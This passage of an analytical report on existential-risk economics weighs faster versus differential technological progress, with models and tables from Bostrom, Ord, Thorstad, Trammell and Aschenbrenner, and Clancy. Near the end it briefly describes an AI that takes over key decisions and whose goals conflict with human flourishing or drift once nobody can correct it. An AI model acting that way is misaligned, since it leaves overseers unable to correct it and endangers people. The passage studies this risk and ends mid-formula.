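The value of faster progress depends most on the share of the present hazard that accrues with time. Much of this year's hazard, as opposed to this century's, may well come from things that already exist. Nuclear war is a human-made state risk, and so is the danger from a widespread ability to engineer pathogens. It is therefore too quick to infer, as one argument on the EA Forum does, that most existential risk must come from transitions because most of it is human-made, and human-made risks are typically transition risks while natural ones are typically state risks.

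Bostrom nevertheless judged that the state risks the world faces before advanced AI are low compared with the risk of the transition to it. This is one of his main reasons for thinking that faster progress in computer hardware is probably bad. Another is that abundant hardware would let people build powerful AI by brute force, with less understanding of what they were building.

*Superintelligence 27* also reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei, who argued that the absence of visible alien civilisations is evidence of larger state risks. Astronomers can detect something like 10²² stars, and nobody has seen a sign of a civilisation spreading among them, so something must make such civilisations extremely rare. If that obstacle lies ahead of us, it probably isn't an AI that destroys its makers and then spreads through space, because we would be able to see that too. We should therefore worry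 more about whatever might destroy humanity before it builds advanced AI, including dangers nobody has thought of.

This argument depends on the obstacle being ahead of us, but it may be behind us if the hard part was the origin of life or of complex cells. One reader of the guide pointed out that an AI could destroy a civilisation without colonising the universe. Another thought that the known risks, even together, didn't look nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation, which made it more likely that the obstacle was behind us. The absence of any sign of other civilisations is at best weak evidence about the size of today's state risk.

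On Ord's estimates, the value of a year's advance depends heavily on which dangers are state risks and which are transition risks. His total risk is about 0.18% a year, of which AI accounts for about 0.105 percentage points and everything else for about 0.077. Suppose progress would eventually end all these dangers, and the future is worth a million u₀. If all of them are state risks, a year's advance is worth about 1,800 u₀. If AI is instead a transition risk with ζ = 1, the advance is worth about 770 u₀. If nuclear war is the only state risk and everything else is a transition risk with ζ = 1, it is worth only about 10 u₀.

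The advance would be harmful if the danger from AI rose more steeply with the speed of progress. If AI is still the only transition risk but its danger rises with the square of that speed, a year's advance removes 0.077 percentage points of state risk and adds 0.105 points of transition risk, for a net loss of about 280 u₀. On these numbers, the advance stops being beneficial when the exponent ζ reaches about 1.7.

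## Will the danger ever end, and does growing wealth end it?

The large benefits calculated so far depend on the danger ending, or at least becoming very small. If extinction risk stays at 0.1% a year forever, a one-year advance does not change that risk, and humanity is certain to go extinct eventually at any speed of progress.

Advancing progress permanently reduces humanity's exposure to extinction risk only if we are living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, a limited period of high risk followed by lasting safety if humanity survives. The later risk needn't be zero. In the table below, the risk is 0.1% a year for 200 years and then drops to a lower level forever. Every year is as good as the present one, and the risk depends only on how far civilisation has progressed.

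| Yearly hazard after the first 200 years | Value of the future (W) | Value of a one-year advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (no drop) | 1,000 u₀ | 0 |
| 0.01% | 8,400 u₀ | 7 u₀ |
| 0.001% | 82,000 u₀ | 81 u₀ |
| 1 in a million | 819,000 u₀ | 818 u₀ |

Humanity has no chance of surviving forever in any of these cases. But if the yearly extinction risk falls to one in a million, humanity can expect to last another million years once it survives the dangerous period, which is nearly as valuable as the million perfectly safe years in earlier examples. The argument for faster progress therefore works only if there is a very large drop in risk, and the drop must be largest if today's risk is high.

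### Thorstad's case for a modest future

David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high level of risk makes it less valuable to reduce risk, unless the danger will soon end. He starts from a simple model by Toby Ord, in which every century is equally good and has the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future, measured in centuries like this one, is

(1 − r) / r

If the risk is 20% a century, a little above Ord's estimate of one in six, the future is worth only four centuries, compared with 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1% a century.

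Suppose a policy halves extinction risk this century and has no effect afterwards. If the risk is otherwise 20% per century, the policy raises humanity's chance of surviving this century by ten percentage points, and if humanity survives, it can expect five centuries in total, including this one. If the risk is 2% per century, the policy raises the chance by only one point, but humanity can expect fifty centuries if it survives this one. In both cases, the policy adds half a century in expectation. Even removing all of this century's risk would add only one century.

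*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) applies the same reasoning to estimates of how many people will ever live. William MacAskill has suggested that if ten billion people live on Earth in each century for the next 500 million years, there will be 50 quadrillion future lives. With a constant extinction risk of 20% a century, the expected number falls to about 40 billion, and with a risk of 0.1% it is about ten trillion.

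Reducing risk is worth more if the future keeps improving, but mostly when the risk is already low. If the value of each century grows with the square of time, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century when the risk is 20% per century, and 49,950 times as much when it is 0.2%. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán proves that the expected value of the future stays finite even if value grows with the cube of time, as long as the risk levels off above zero. A finite value can still be enormous, but a high and permanent risk keeps it modest.

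Thorstad accepts that a time of perils could make the value very high again, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. The next table applies his reasoning to a one-year advance. In the table, the risk is 20% a century, or about 0.22% a year, until the danger ends, and one in a million a year afterwards.

| Length of the dangerous period | Chance of reaching safety | Value of a one-year advance |
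|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 64% | 1,430 u₀ |
| 500 years | 33% | 730 u₀ |
| 1,000 years | 11% | 240 u₀ |
| 2,000 years | 1.2% | 26 u₀ |
| 5,000 years | 0.001% | 0.03 u₀ |

A longer dangerous period makes the advance less valuable because humanity is less likely to reach the safe era. Even a million safe years have little expected value now if humanity will almost certainly go extinct before they begin.

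### Reasons for expecting safety

People who think today's risk is high usually blame powerful new technology. But future technology will be even more powerful, which suggests that the risk will rise. Thorstad examines several reasons to expect it to fall instead.

Sagan and Ord both hope that humanity will become wise enough to manage its own power. Thorstad finds this too vague to support a large drop in risk, and asks what particular improvements could achieve. If a country with 5% of the world's population began to act on behalf of everyone, it would have twenty times as many people to protect, and so up to twenty times as much reason to reduce existential risk. He considers this far too little. Governments could also become more patient, for example by appointing commissioners to represent future generations, but voters might well reject a government much more patient than they are.

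Settling other planets might also reduce the danger. It would protect well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are very unlikely to devastate two planets in quick succession. But natural dangers make up only a tiny part of the high estimates of extinction risk. Thorstad thinks an AI that had taken control of the Earth could probably deal with a few colonists on Mars too. Settlements many light-years apart might have time to prepare for a disaster elsewhere, but humanity won't have these for many millennia.

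He leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could end the danger, perhaps by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every risk, because it involves too many questions for one paper. This omission is significant because many of the people he criticises expect AI to transform the world within their lifetimes.

Even if humanity reaches safety, every later generation has to preserve it. Thorstad describes this as a coordination problem between generations. If the aim is an average risk of one in a million per century, and this generation runs a risk of one in ten, it would take 100,000 later generations with no risk to bring the average down to the target. Each generation suffers only a small part of the harm of extinction, and none can monitor or punish the generations after it.

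The danger might also return after a quiet period. Muñoz Morán compares a future with one time of perils to a future with two. In his main scenarios, the second period reduces the value of lowering risk today by about a fifth. A danger that returns once weakens the argument much less than one that never ends.

Thorstad concludes that the reasons for expecting safety are inconclusive. This is weaker than claiming that the danger will be permanent, and the difference matters a lot when we average over the possibilities that the danger ends and that it doesn't.

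### What a 10% chance of safety is worth

Suppose we give a 90% chance to the hazard staying at 0.1% a year forever and a 10% chance to it falling to one in a million a year after 200 years. A one-year advance is worth nothing in the first case and 818 u₀ in the second, so its expected value is about 82 u₀. The expected value of the future is about 83,000 u₀, compared with 819,000 u₀ if the hazard were certain to fall. A 10% credence in lasting safety therefore keeps about a tenth of the long-run value, and a 1% credence keeps about a hundredth.

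As long as the hazard depends only on the stage of progress, the largest possible loss from an advance is the value of the skipped year. Since the possible gain is 818 u₀, a credence of little more than 0.1% in the time of perils is enough to break even. Doubts about the time of perils can therefore make the expected benefit much smaller without turning it into a harm.

In an essay for the magazine Works in Progress, Leopold Aschenbrenner made the related argument that we should act as though a long future is possible, because if a catastrophe is inevitable, nothing we do can secure that future.

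But the 10% needs some support, because choosing a different number could make the benefit as large or as small as we liked. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that if technology has made the world more dangerous so far, then under their simplest model we would be speeding up in "the blind hope that the associated risk trend eventually reverses". They offer an economic reason to expect the reversal.

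### Why richer people might buy more safety

Some economists think pollution rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to care more about clean air than about extra goods. They call this the environmental Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner suggested in 2020 that existential risk might follow the same pattern.

As people become richer, an extra dollar of consumption adds less to their lives. Their lives are also better, so they have more to lose by dying. Both changes make them willing to give up a larger share of their income for safety. In Works in Progress, Aschenbrenner compares the responses to two pandemics. In 1918, American restrictions lasted about a month on average. In 2020, a much richer society shut down far more of daily life for a disease that was arguably less deadly.

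In the 2020 model, society divides its workers and researchers between producing consumption goods and producing safety. Consumption creates danger and safety work reduces it, while population growth drives technological progress. The 2024 paper by Trammell and Aschenbrenner replaces this with a single path of technology and a single choice. Technology, A, sets the most that people could consume. A planner decides what fraction of it, x, they actually consume, so consumption is

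C = A × x

Society gives up the rest for the sake of safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning dangerous ways of producing goods. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ is a constant. The exponent α determines how quickly danger grows with technology if society makes no sacrifices. The exponent β determines how much the sacrifices help. If β is 2, for example, consuming half of what is possible cuts the hazard to a quarter.

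The model requires β to be larger than α, which means that the danger would fall if people held their consumption constant and put all the gains from new technology into safety. Otherwise, even that would not reduce the danger, and humanity could avoid catastrophe only by reducing its consumption to nothing.

The planner discounts future well-being, and so cares very little about people who will live thousands of years from now. Even so, the planner doesn't want the present population to die. Once society starts making sacrifices, the best choice is the one where a little more consumption is worth exactly as much as the safety it costs:

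C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v

The left side is the benefit of raising consumption by a small percentage. On the right, β × δ is the resulting increase in the hazard, and v is the discounted value of the future that the hazard threatens.

γ (gamma) measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Each time consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar is divided by 2^γ. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much after each doubling, so a 1% rise in consumption is as valuable to a rich person as to a poor one. If γ is 1.5, a 1% rise is worth about 71% as much after each doubling.

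In a poor society with little dangerous technology, extra consumption is worth more than extra safety even when people already consume everything they can. So they give up no consumption for safety, and the hazard rises with technology. Eventually the hazard and the value of the future become high enough, and the benefit of extra consumption low enough, that extra safety is worth more. People then start giving up consumption for safety, and the hazard falls.

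### Why γ has to exceed 1

Whether the hazard falls fast enough for lasting survival depends on γ. We can rearrange the planner's condition to give the hazard directly:

δ = C^(1−γ) / (β × v)

With steady growth in technology, there are three possibilities:

| γ | Long-run hazard | Chance of lasting survival |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Settles at a constant level above zero | Zero |
| Exactly 1 | Falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time | Zero |
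| Above 1 | Falls by a roughly constant percentage each year | Above zero |

If γ is below 1, people keep getting large benefits from extra consumption. The numerator and denominator of the fraction grow at the same rate in the long run, so the hazard stops falling. If γ is exactly 1, the numerator is constant and v grows steadily, so the hazard approaches zero, but too slowly to keep the cumulative risk finite.

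If γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make life. The value of the future therefore approaches a ceiling, while the benefit of further consumption shrinks towards zero. The hazard shrinks along with that benefit, fast enough for the cumulative risk to be finite.

Economists' estimates of γ are usually above 1, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe values up to 2 as standard. These estimates support the argument, but they come from how people behave at ordinary incomes. The argument holds only if γ stays above 1 at incomes thousands or millions of times higher, where nobody has measured it.

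### The simulated economy

The ten-year leap described earlier took place in a simulation of this curve, which the two economists start in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They chose these values:

| Quantity | Value | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 1.5 | Central estimate in macroeconomics |
| Discount rate (ρ) | 2% a year | Central estimate in macroeconomics |
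| Growth of technology (g) | 2% a year | Central estimate in macroeconomics |
| Technology in 1949 (A₀) | 2 | Makes a year of life today worth four times a person's yearly consumption |
| α and β | 1 and 2 | Give a clear rise and fall in the hazard |
| δ̄ | 0.00012 | Makes today's hazard about 0.1% a year, the figure used by Nicholas Stern |

The hazard peaks about 25 years from now, at just under 0.18%. It then declines, eventually by about 0.4% a year, halving roughly every 170 years. More than 90% of the remaining cumulative risk comes after the peak. Humanity's chance of lasting survival is about 65%, and the leap adds about 0.7 percentage points.

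A century after the peak, this safety requires people to give up about 70% of what they could consume. They still consume about twice as much as they did at the peak, because technology has advanced more than sevenfold. The world now gives up far less. Ord estimated that in 2020 it spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk, out of total consumption of more than $70 trillion. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this estimate is probably far too low, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of safety measures that also serve other purposes.

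In the basic simulation, people sacrifice nothing for safety until the hazard peaks, which doesn't match the past few decades. A second version therefore makes the first small sacrifices extremely effective. Safety spending then starts early and grows while the hazard is still rising, but in the long run the hazard declines at the same rate as in the basic simulation.

### How expected growth buys safety now

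In this model, faster progress shortens the time spent at each level of technology. It can also make people spend more on safety before they become richer, because a better future is more worth protecting.

This effect enters the hazard formula through v. With the simulation's numbers, a 10% rise in the value of the future leads people to make sacrifices that cut the current hazard by about 7%. Because v has a ceiling, even the prospect of unlimited wealth would cut the hazard at its peak by only about a fifth. A small rise in v has no effect before the peak, when people aren't yet making sacrifices. The effect also contributes nothing to the 0.7 points from the ten-year leap, because people can't anticipate a sudden leap.

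Making people richer can raise their concern about existential risk, much as making them more patient does. In Works in Progress, Aschenbrenner calculates that doubling consumption might raise this concern as much as lowering the discount rate from 2% to 1.4%. He suggests that relieving poverty could even turn out to be the best way to reduce the risk. The later model gives less support to this idea. With the simulation's values of α and β, once people are very rich, a given percentage increase in technology does more for survival than the same percentage cut in the discount rate only if γ is above 3.

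### Does consumption cause the danger?

Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has several objections to the 2020 version, in which consumption creates the danger. This fits climate change, where people cause damage by burning fuel. But in *High risk, low reward*, he points out that most people who think existential risk is high worry more about AI and engineered pathogens. Those dangers come from what people know how to build, and have little to do with how much they consume.

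He also doubts that moving workers and researchers into safety work would always help. No amount of extra labour could stop a large asteroid with current technology. Better technology might allow people to deflect one, but they could also use it to direct one towards the Earth, so Ord thinks developing it would be a bad idea.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply briefly that their new model is robust to Thorstad's criticism. In this model, technology raises the hazard directly, through A^α, and the planner can respond by banning its dangerous uses. This answers the complaint that the earlier model treated consumption as the only source of danger.

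It doesn't answer the doubt about whether people can buy safety. Since x equals C/A, we can also write the hazard as

δ = δ̄ × A^(α−β) × C^β

The model assumes that β is larger than α, so better technology always makes people safer if they hold their consumption constant. It also assumes that giving up all consumption would eliminate the danger. Neither assumption would hold if one person with a cheap laboratory could create a deadly pathogen, whatever everyone else sacrificed. In that case, growing wealth might never end the danger. Aschenbrenner accepted in Works in Progress that humanity might be this fragile.

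Some evidence suggests that safety is cheap at the moment. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley estimate that spending $400 billion over ten years would lower the chance of an existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. That would cut the risk by 5% for about 0.06% of the world's consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that this implies a β of at least 87, far above the 2 in their simulation. With β at 87 and the other numbers unchanged, the hazard would eventually fall by about 1% a year instead of 0.4%.

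However, the estimate covers only the first and cheapest measures. If later ones are much less effective, β will be lower by the time people need them. The two economists also analyse a world with many independent safeguards, where a catastrophe happens only if all of them fail. The hazard again falls by about 1% a year in the long run, which shows that the Kuznets curve doesn't depend on one particular formula. But this version also assumes that people can always add another safeguard that works.

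### Growth has to last long enough

The Kuznets curve also depends on technology improving for a very long time, which is a problem if Paul Christiano is right that growth must level off. After a thousand years of 2% growth, technology would be several hundred million times as productive as it is now, yet the hazard in the simulation would still be about 0.003% a year. If growth then stopped and the hazard stayed at that level, humanity could expect to last only about another 35,000 years. W would be about 24,000 u₀ if every year were as good as the present one, and a year's advance today would be worth a little over 20 u₀.

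Lasting survival doesn't require growth to continue at a constant percentage forever. If technology eventually grows in proportion to t^k, where t is time, then with the simulation's numbers k must be above 5 for lasting survival to be possible. A civilisation whose resources grew with the cube of time as it spread through space would fall short. If β is 87, k only has to be slightly above 2, so cubic growth would be enough. The effectiveness of safety spending therefore affects both how fast the danger falls and whether it falls far enough before growth slows.

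Growth could also slow much sooner. Thorstad cites demographers who expect the world's population to peak by 2100 and then decline, perhaps permanently. He notes that a shrinking population might end economic growth and leave society less able to protect itself. This would especially affect Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, in which population growth drives all technological progress.

### When governments spend too little

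The planner in these models always makes the best choice for the present population, given its degree of impatience, but real governments may not. Trammell and Aschenbrenner report that Shulman and Thornley think current policy is far from optimal even for people who care little about the distant future. They estimate that if the catastrophe would kill everyone, cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points would save eight million of the people now alive, on average, at a cost of $50,000 each. Thorstad notes that many governments are willing to pay tens of thousands of dollars for one year of life.

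One reason for the neglect is that safety from extinction is a global public good. Every country benefits from it, whoever pays. Thorstad and Aschenbrenner both accept that countries may therefore leave the work to one another, as they have often done with climate change.

To estimate how much this might matter, we can simulate a world of twenty equal countries, each of which creates a twentieth of the danger and counts only the deaths of its own citizens. Each country then has a twentieth of the planner's reason to make sacrifices. The hazard rises for about 135 years instead of 25, and peaks at about 1.6% a year. It eventually falls, but the chance of lasting survival is only about 2%, compared with 65% under the planner.

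Thorstad considered a twentyfold increase in concern far too small to end a time of perils. In this model, the same increase changes the outcome from almost certain extinction to probable survival, but only because spending money can reduce the risk.

A one-year advance removes the same share of risk in both cases because today's hazard is the same. But if a million safe years follow the danger, the advance is worth about 650 u₀ under the planner and only about 20 u₀ in the divided world.

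Military rivalry could be a bigger problem for the Kuznets curve, which depends on people valuing extra consumption less as they grow richer. A government may value being stronger than its rivals just as much when everyone is ten times richer. If a dangerous technology gives it an advantage, greater wealth would then do little to make it give the technology up.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their policy conclusion holds only to the extent that governments balance consumption against safety, or eventually will. If governments act late or neglect safety to a constant degree, the dangerous period is worse but can still end. If they never respond to growing danger, the hazard in the model keeps rising with technology, and survival is impossible however rich people become.

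## What if only some kinds of progress speed up?

Wealth and good policy can end a dangerous period only if protection keeps up with the danger. In this report so far, advancing progress by a year has meant moving everything forward together, including dangerous inventions and the defences against them. No real policy does that, since a research grant or a faster computer chip speeds up some kinds of progress a lot and others hardly at all.

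### Protection that keeps to the calendar

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's earlier example, in which protection improves on a fixed schedule, shows how badly an unbalanced acceleration can turn out. The hazard rate is

δ = A(t) / (1 + t)²

where A(t) is the level of technology at time t and (1 + t)² is the protection.

If technology grows as A = (1 + t)^k, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(k−2). The cumulative risk over all future time is then 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1, and infinite otherwise.

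| k | Cumulative risk (X) | Chance of lasting survival (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (technology stands still) | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1.5 | Infinite | Zero |

When k is 1.5, the hazard rate is 1/√(1 + t). It still falls towards zero, but so slowly that the risk accumulated by time t, which is 2√(1 + t) − 2, grows without limit.

Stopping technological progress is the safest choice in this table, whereas earlier it made extinction certain. The results differ because protection here keeps improving even if technology stops.

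We can also use the example to take apart the value of a one-year advance. The hazard starts at 1 per unit of time, so a century is a more sensible unit than a year, and today's hazard is then about 1% a year. With k at 0.5, moving different things forward by one year has these effects:

| What moves a year ahead | Change in cumulative risk |
|---|---|
| Technology only | +0.33 percentage points |
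| Protection only | −1.33 percentage points |
| Both | −1 percentage point |

The last row is the familiar result that a year of progress removes one year's hazard. This reduction combines a harm from earlier technology with a larger benefit from earlier protection. A policy that moves technology ahead by a year therefore still lowers the risk if it also moves protection ahead by more than three months.

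The example is extreme because better technology does not improve protection. The opposite extreme is the model in which an ideal planner adjusts protection to whatever technology exists.

### What can and can't be hurried

Institutional progress probably depends mostly on how much calendar time passes. Governments need years to negotiate a treaty on dangerous research, and more years of inspections before they trust one another to keep it. Norms also change slowly, since a profession often changes its habits only as new people replace old ones. In some research, each experiment has to wait for the result of the last, and better computers don't shorten a trial that follows patients for five years.

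Other protections speed up with technology. Cheaper genetic sequencing makes it easier to spot a new disease, and advances in biology make vaccines faster to design. A richer country can also afford larger stockpiles and cleaner indoor air.

But an invention protects people only once it reaches them. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, estimates that a scientific discovery takes about 20 years to become a technology in the richest countries, and another 54 years to benefit the average person worldwide. He gets the second figure by comparing the whole world with the leading scientific countries. In 2019, for example, world life expectancy was 72.8 years, a level the United States had reached in 1976. An engineered virus could spread around the world in weeks. Even if researchers discovered on the same day how to make a pathogen and how to stop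 it, much of the world might face the danger long before it had the protection.

An emergency can shorten these delays. Clancy cites a finding that about 5% of new academic papers after May 2020 were related to covid-19. That shows how quickly scientists can start working on a problem, but they may still take a long time to solve it.

### Choosing what to speed up

If some kinds of progress raise extinction risk and others lower it, we would do better to speed up only the protective kinds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this in 2002 under the name "differential technological development", and he also argued for slowing technologies that raise existential risk. It may be enough to change the order in which technologies arrive, without giving up any of them forever, so that a good vaccine system exists before anyone can cheaply design a pathogen.

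Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that balanced acceleration may not be the best option. They think supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well lower pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research would.

Speeding up only protective technology can bring a large gain. In the earlier two-century example, the yearly hazard rises from 0.01% to 0.1% over a century and falls to zero over the next. Suppose dangerous technology causes the whole rise and protective technology the whole fall. Making only the dangerous technology arrive a year earlier adds 0.09 percentage points to cumulative risk. Making only the protective technology arrive a year earlier subtracts 0.1 percentage points, ten times the reduction of 0.01 from speeding up both.

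Christiano gave the same ratio in *On progress and prosperity*, judging differential progress to be about ten times as important as overall progress. He offered no calculation, and the numbers chosen for this example match his by coincidence. The ratio is high when today's hazard is small compared with the dangers ahead. At the peak of the hazard it would be 1, because further advances in dangerous technology would not raise the hazard.

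Christiano was thinking of knowledge and judgement as well as technology. He thought understanding where AI is heading is probably more important than making it arrive sooner, and that better collective decisions matter more than automation. He guessed that progress in the social sciences helps the balance on average, while progress in the hard sciences hurts it. But he noted that the line between helpful and harmful progress could fall elsewhere. For instance, if wealth caused the danger and technology reduced it, people would be safest if they were as poor as possible for their level of technology. We can't infer where the line is from past improvements in living standards, because they show only the combined effect of all kinds of progress.

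In growth models by Jones (2016) and Aschenbrenner (2020), inventors can work on safety instead of ordinary technology, and more of them do so as societies get richer. Clancy finds signs of such a shift in rich countries. Health makes up a growing share of their research, and the cost of complying with health, safety and environmental rules in the United States has risen sharply since 1970. But these measures cover ordinary dangers and don't show that anyone is spending more to prevent extinction.

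### Telling safe research from dangerous research

In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that useful and harmful research lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He thought governments' attempts to keep military science apart from open science had succeeded for perhaps five years at a time. He expected any division into useful and harmful subjects to break down within a decade.

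Clancy replies that a few years might be enough. If advanced AI is coming soon and could help control the danger, even a temporary delay to the most harmful research could be very valuable. Some research is also unusually easy to recognize as risky, such as gain-of-function experiments, which give a virus new abilities in order to study it. Clancy doesn't think these cases are typical. Most research looks harmless when it begins, and its dangerous uses may depend on later discoveries in another field.

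We can use the two-century example to see how accurately a funder has to sort protective technology from dangerous technology. Suppose the funder can advance technology by one year in total, divided between the two kinds.

| Share that turns out protective | Change in cumulative risk |
|---|---|
| 100% | −0.1 percentage points |
| 60% | −0.024 percentage points |
| 50% | −0.005 percentage points |
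| 40% | +0.014 percentage points |

Getting it right 60% of the time is nearly five times as good as an even split. So differential progress could be worth pursuing even if von Neumann is right that a clean separation is impossible. But a funder who is slightly worse than chance does harm.

### Clancy's model of faster science

Clancy considers a philanthropist who makes scientific institutions more effective. Everyone becomes a little richer and healthier, but the discoveries that let terrorists engineer deadly viruses also come sooner. He leaves out the dangers of AI itself, because most AI progress happens in companies, outside the academic system the philanthropist would affect.

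To value a year of science, he compares the world as it is with one in which all science stops for a year. His main assumptions are as follows:

- The benefits arrive after 74 years, the sum of the two delays described above. From then on, the year of science makes incomes 0.25% higher and also improves health.
- The danger begins in about 15 years. A one-year pause in science would delay it by a year. Once it begins, each person's chance of dying in any given year is higher by d.
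- Each year there is a 2% chance that the world changes so much that past trends are no longer a guide. Clancy puts most of this down to AI. He leaves any effects after that change out of the main calculation, so the 2% works like a discount rate.

Clancy calls the dangerous period the "time of perils." In his main model, only a larger change in the world ends this period, and more science never does. The acceleration is therefore unbalanced, because it makes the period start sooner without making it end sooner.

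He introduces the model with a parent whose child will be born just as the danger begins. If science brings the danger forward by a year, the child has an extra chance d of dying, in which case the grandchild is never born, so the expected loss is 2d lifetimes. The benefits come late enough that only the grandchild gets them. They make the grandchild's life about 0.39% better, roughly 0.13% from income and 0.26% from health. Science is therefore worth having if d is below about 0.19%, and the full model gives a similar answer.

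### Returns without extinction

Clancy infers d from forecasts of engineered pandemics of different sizes, made in the 2022 existential-risk tournament. The forecasts come from up to 89 superforecasters and 14 biosecurity experts, and he adjusts them for the chance that AI or some other catastrophe transforms the world first. The superforecasters' answers imply an extra 0.0021% chance of death each year, equivalent to one more pandemic as deadly as covid-19 was in 2021 every 48 years or so. The experts' answers imply an extra 0.0385%, or one about every two and a half years.

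The table shows how much good a dollar spent on science does, as a multiple of the good done by giving it to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

| Forecast | Extra yearly mortality (d) | Return, simple health model | Return, realistic health model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new danger | 0 | 331 | 69 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 326 | 68 |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.0385% | 239 | 48 |

In the simple model, a year of science permanently raises population growth. In the realistic one, births stay constant and health gains shrink as life expectancy rises. Clancy prefers the realistic model, partly because it fits population forecasts better.

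The return falls to zero when d is about 0.15% in the simple model and 0.13% in the realistic one. A d of 0.16% would be like losing half of humanity once every 320 years. The experts' forecast is less than a third of either break-even level, so even if they are right, the benefits of science outweigh the deaths, as long as humanity recovers from each disaster.

The return depends little on when the danger begins. If it began next year instead of in 15 years, and a pause could still delay it by a year, the simple model's return under the experts' forecast would fall only from 239 to 227.

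### Returns with extinction

The result is much less secure if an engineered pandemic could end civilisation. Starting the danger a year earlier then adds one year's extinction risk, which Clancy writes as dₓ. If the future beyond the next great change is worth V, the cost is about

dₓ × V

This is the earlier formula for the value of progress, δ × W, with the opposite sign, because in this case a year of science makes the danger start sooner rather than end sooner.

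The superforecasters' answers imply a dₓ of about 1 in 625,000, and the experts' about 1 in 4,375. Clancy calculates how valuable the future would have to be for this loss to cancel the benefits of science. His unit is a year of life for everyone now alive, which is the same as u₀.

| Forecast | V at which faster science breaks even | Net effect of a year of science if V is 1 million u₀ |
|---|---|---|
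| Superforecasters | 19,000 to 91,000 u₀ | About −1.5 u₀ |
| Biosecurity experts | 95 to 472 u₀ | About −226 u₀ |

The lower figure in each range comes from the realistic health model. The last column, which follows from Clancy's numbers, is negative for both groups. If the future is worth a million present years, faster science would break even only at an extra extinction risk between 1 in 7 million and 1 in 33 million a year. The health and income gains are worth much less than one u₀, so almost any added extinction risk outweighs them.

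However, the comparison counts the benefits of science only until the world changes, while counting the whole future as a possible loss. If a year's lead in science lasted far beyond that point and made later life better, the extra year would increase V, and these figures would understate the benefits.

Clancy favours faster science. He gives a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth, partly because people who are pessimistic about one danger seem to be pessimistic about all of them. The third of participants most worried about AI gave natural events a 0.14% chance of killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100. The least worried third gave 0.01%, although worries about AI should have no bearing on asteroids or volcanoes. He also checked earlier expert forecasts of biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Their middle estimates added up to 2.75 attacks and their lowest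 to 1.23, but only one seems to have happened. A single attack is weak evidence, and we can infer little about extinction from it.

### Could faster science also end the danger?

Clancy gives two more reasons for optimism, and he thinks each is about as likely as not to apply. First, it may already be too late to delay the danger, because scientists have published everything a terrorist would need and only better AI is missing. Second, science may eventually defeat the danger, in which case more science would also make that happen sooner.

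He multiplies a 25% chance that the experts are right by 50% twice, which gives about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. He acknowledges that the losses in those cases could still outweigh the benefits in the others, but he doesn't calculate them because he distrusts models this far from historical experience. If V is a million u₀, the loss is 226 u₀, and 6% of that is about 14 u₀, roughly a hundred times the ordinary benefits of a year of science.

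That counts only the bad outcome, though. The next table gives the change in value for each combination, using the experts' forecast.

| | Danger ends on its original date | Danger ends a year sooner |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger begins a year sooner** | −226 u₀ | 0 |
| **Danger begins on its original date** | 0 | Up to +226 u₀ |

Clancy argues that if science hastens both the start and the end of the danger, humanity spends less time exposed to it. That is true if the acceleration lasts. But a one-year advance made before the danger begins doesn't shorten it, as in the earlier example of the weapon and its defence. Such an advance avoids the loss, but it produces a gain only if the start of the danger is already fixed.

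If Clancy's two 50-50 chances are independent, the best and worst outcomes are equally likely. Their effects would cancel out if only science could end the danger. But he also assumes a 2% yearly chance that something else transforms the world first, so the longer a scientific solution takes, the less likely it is that speeding it up will matter. Given the experts' forecast and Clancy's odds, the expected effect is still a higher risk of extinction.

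The forecasts give some support to the view that the danger will decline. Excluding worlds transformed by AI, the experts' answers imply that the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic killing more than 1% of humanity is 0.41% between 2030 and 2050 and 0.13% in the half-century after that. The superforecasters' answers imply a smaller fall, from 0.06% to 0.05%. Nobody asked either group whether science would cause the decline.

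A philanthropist could also try to make science safer, not just faster. In Clancy's model, the dangerous period lasts 50 years on average, so cutting its yearly extinction risk by 2% throughout would offset one extra year of exposure. A year of science normally cuts ordinary mortality by about 0.26%, so general improvements in science seem unlikely to offset the danger they bring forward. Research aimed at the danger itself would need to achieve a percentage reduction about eight times as large.

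### Growth and safety in AI

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for the growth AI could bring. They define transformative AI as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. With such AI, human labor would no longer limit production, and the economy could grow about as fast as computing power, a rate they put at 20% to 30% a year.

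They assume that such growth requires AI to take over the main decisions as well, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. Catastrophe can then happen in two ways. The AI's goals may conflict with human flourishing from the beginning, or they may fit at first and go wrong later, when nobody can correct them. The probability of catastrophe is

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

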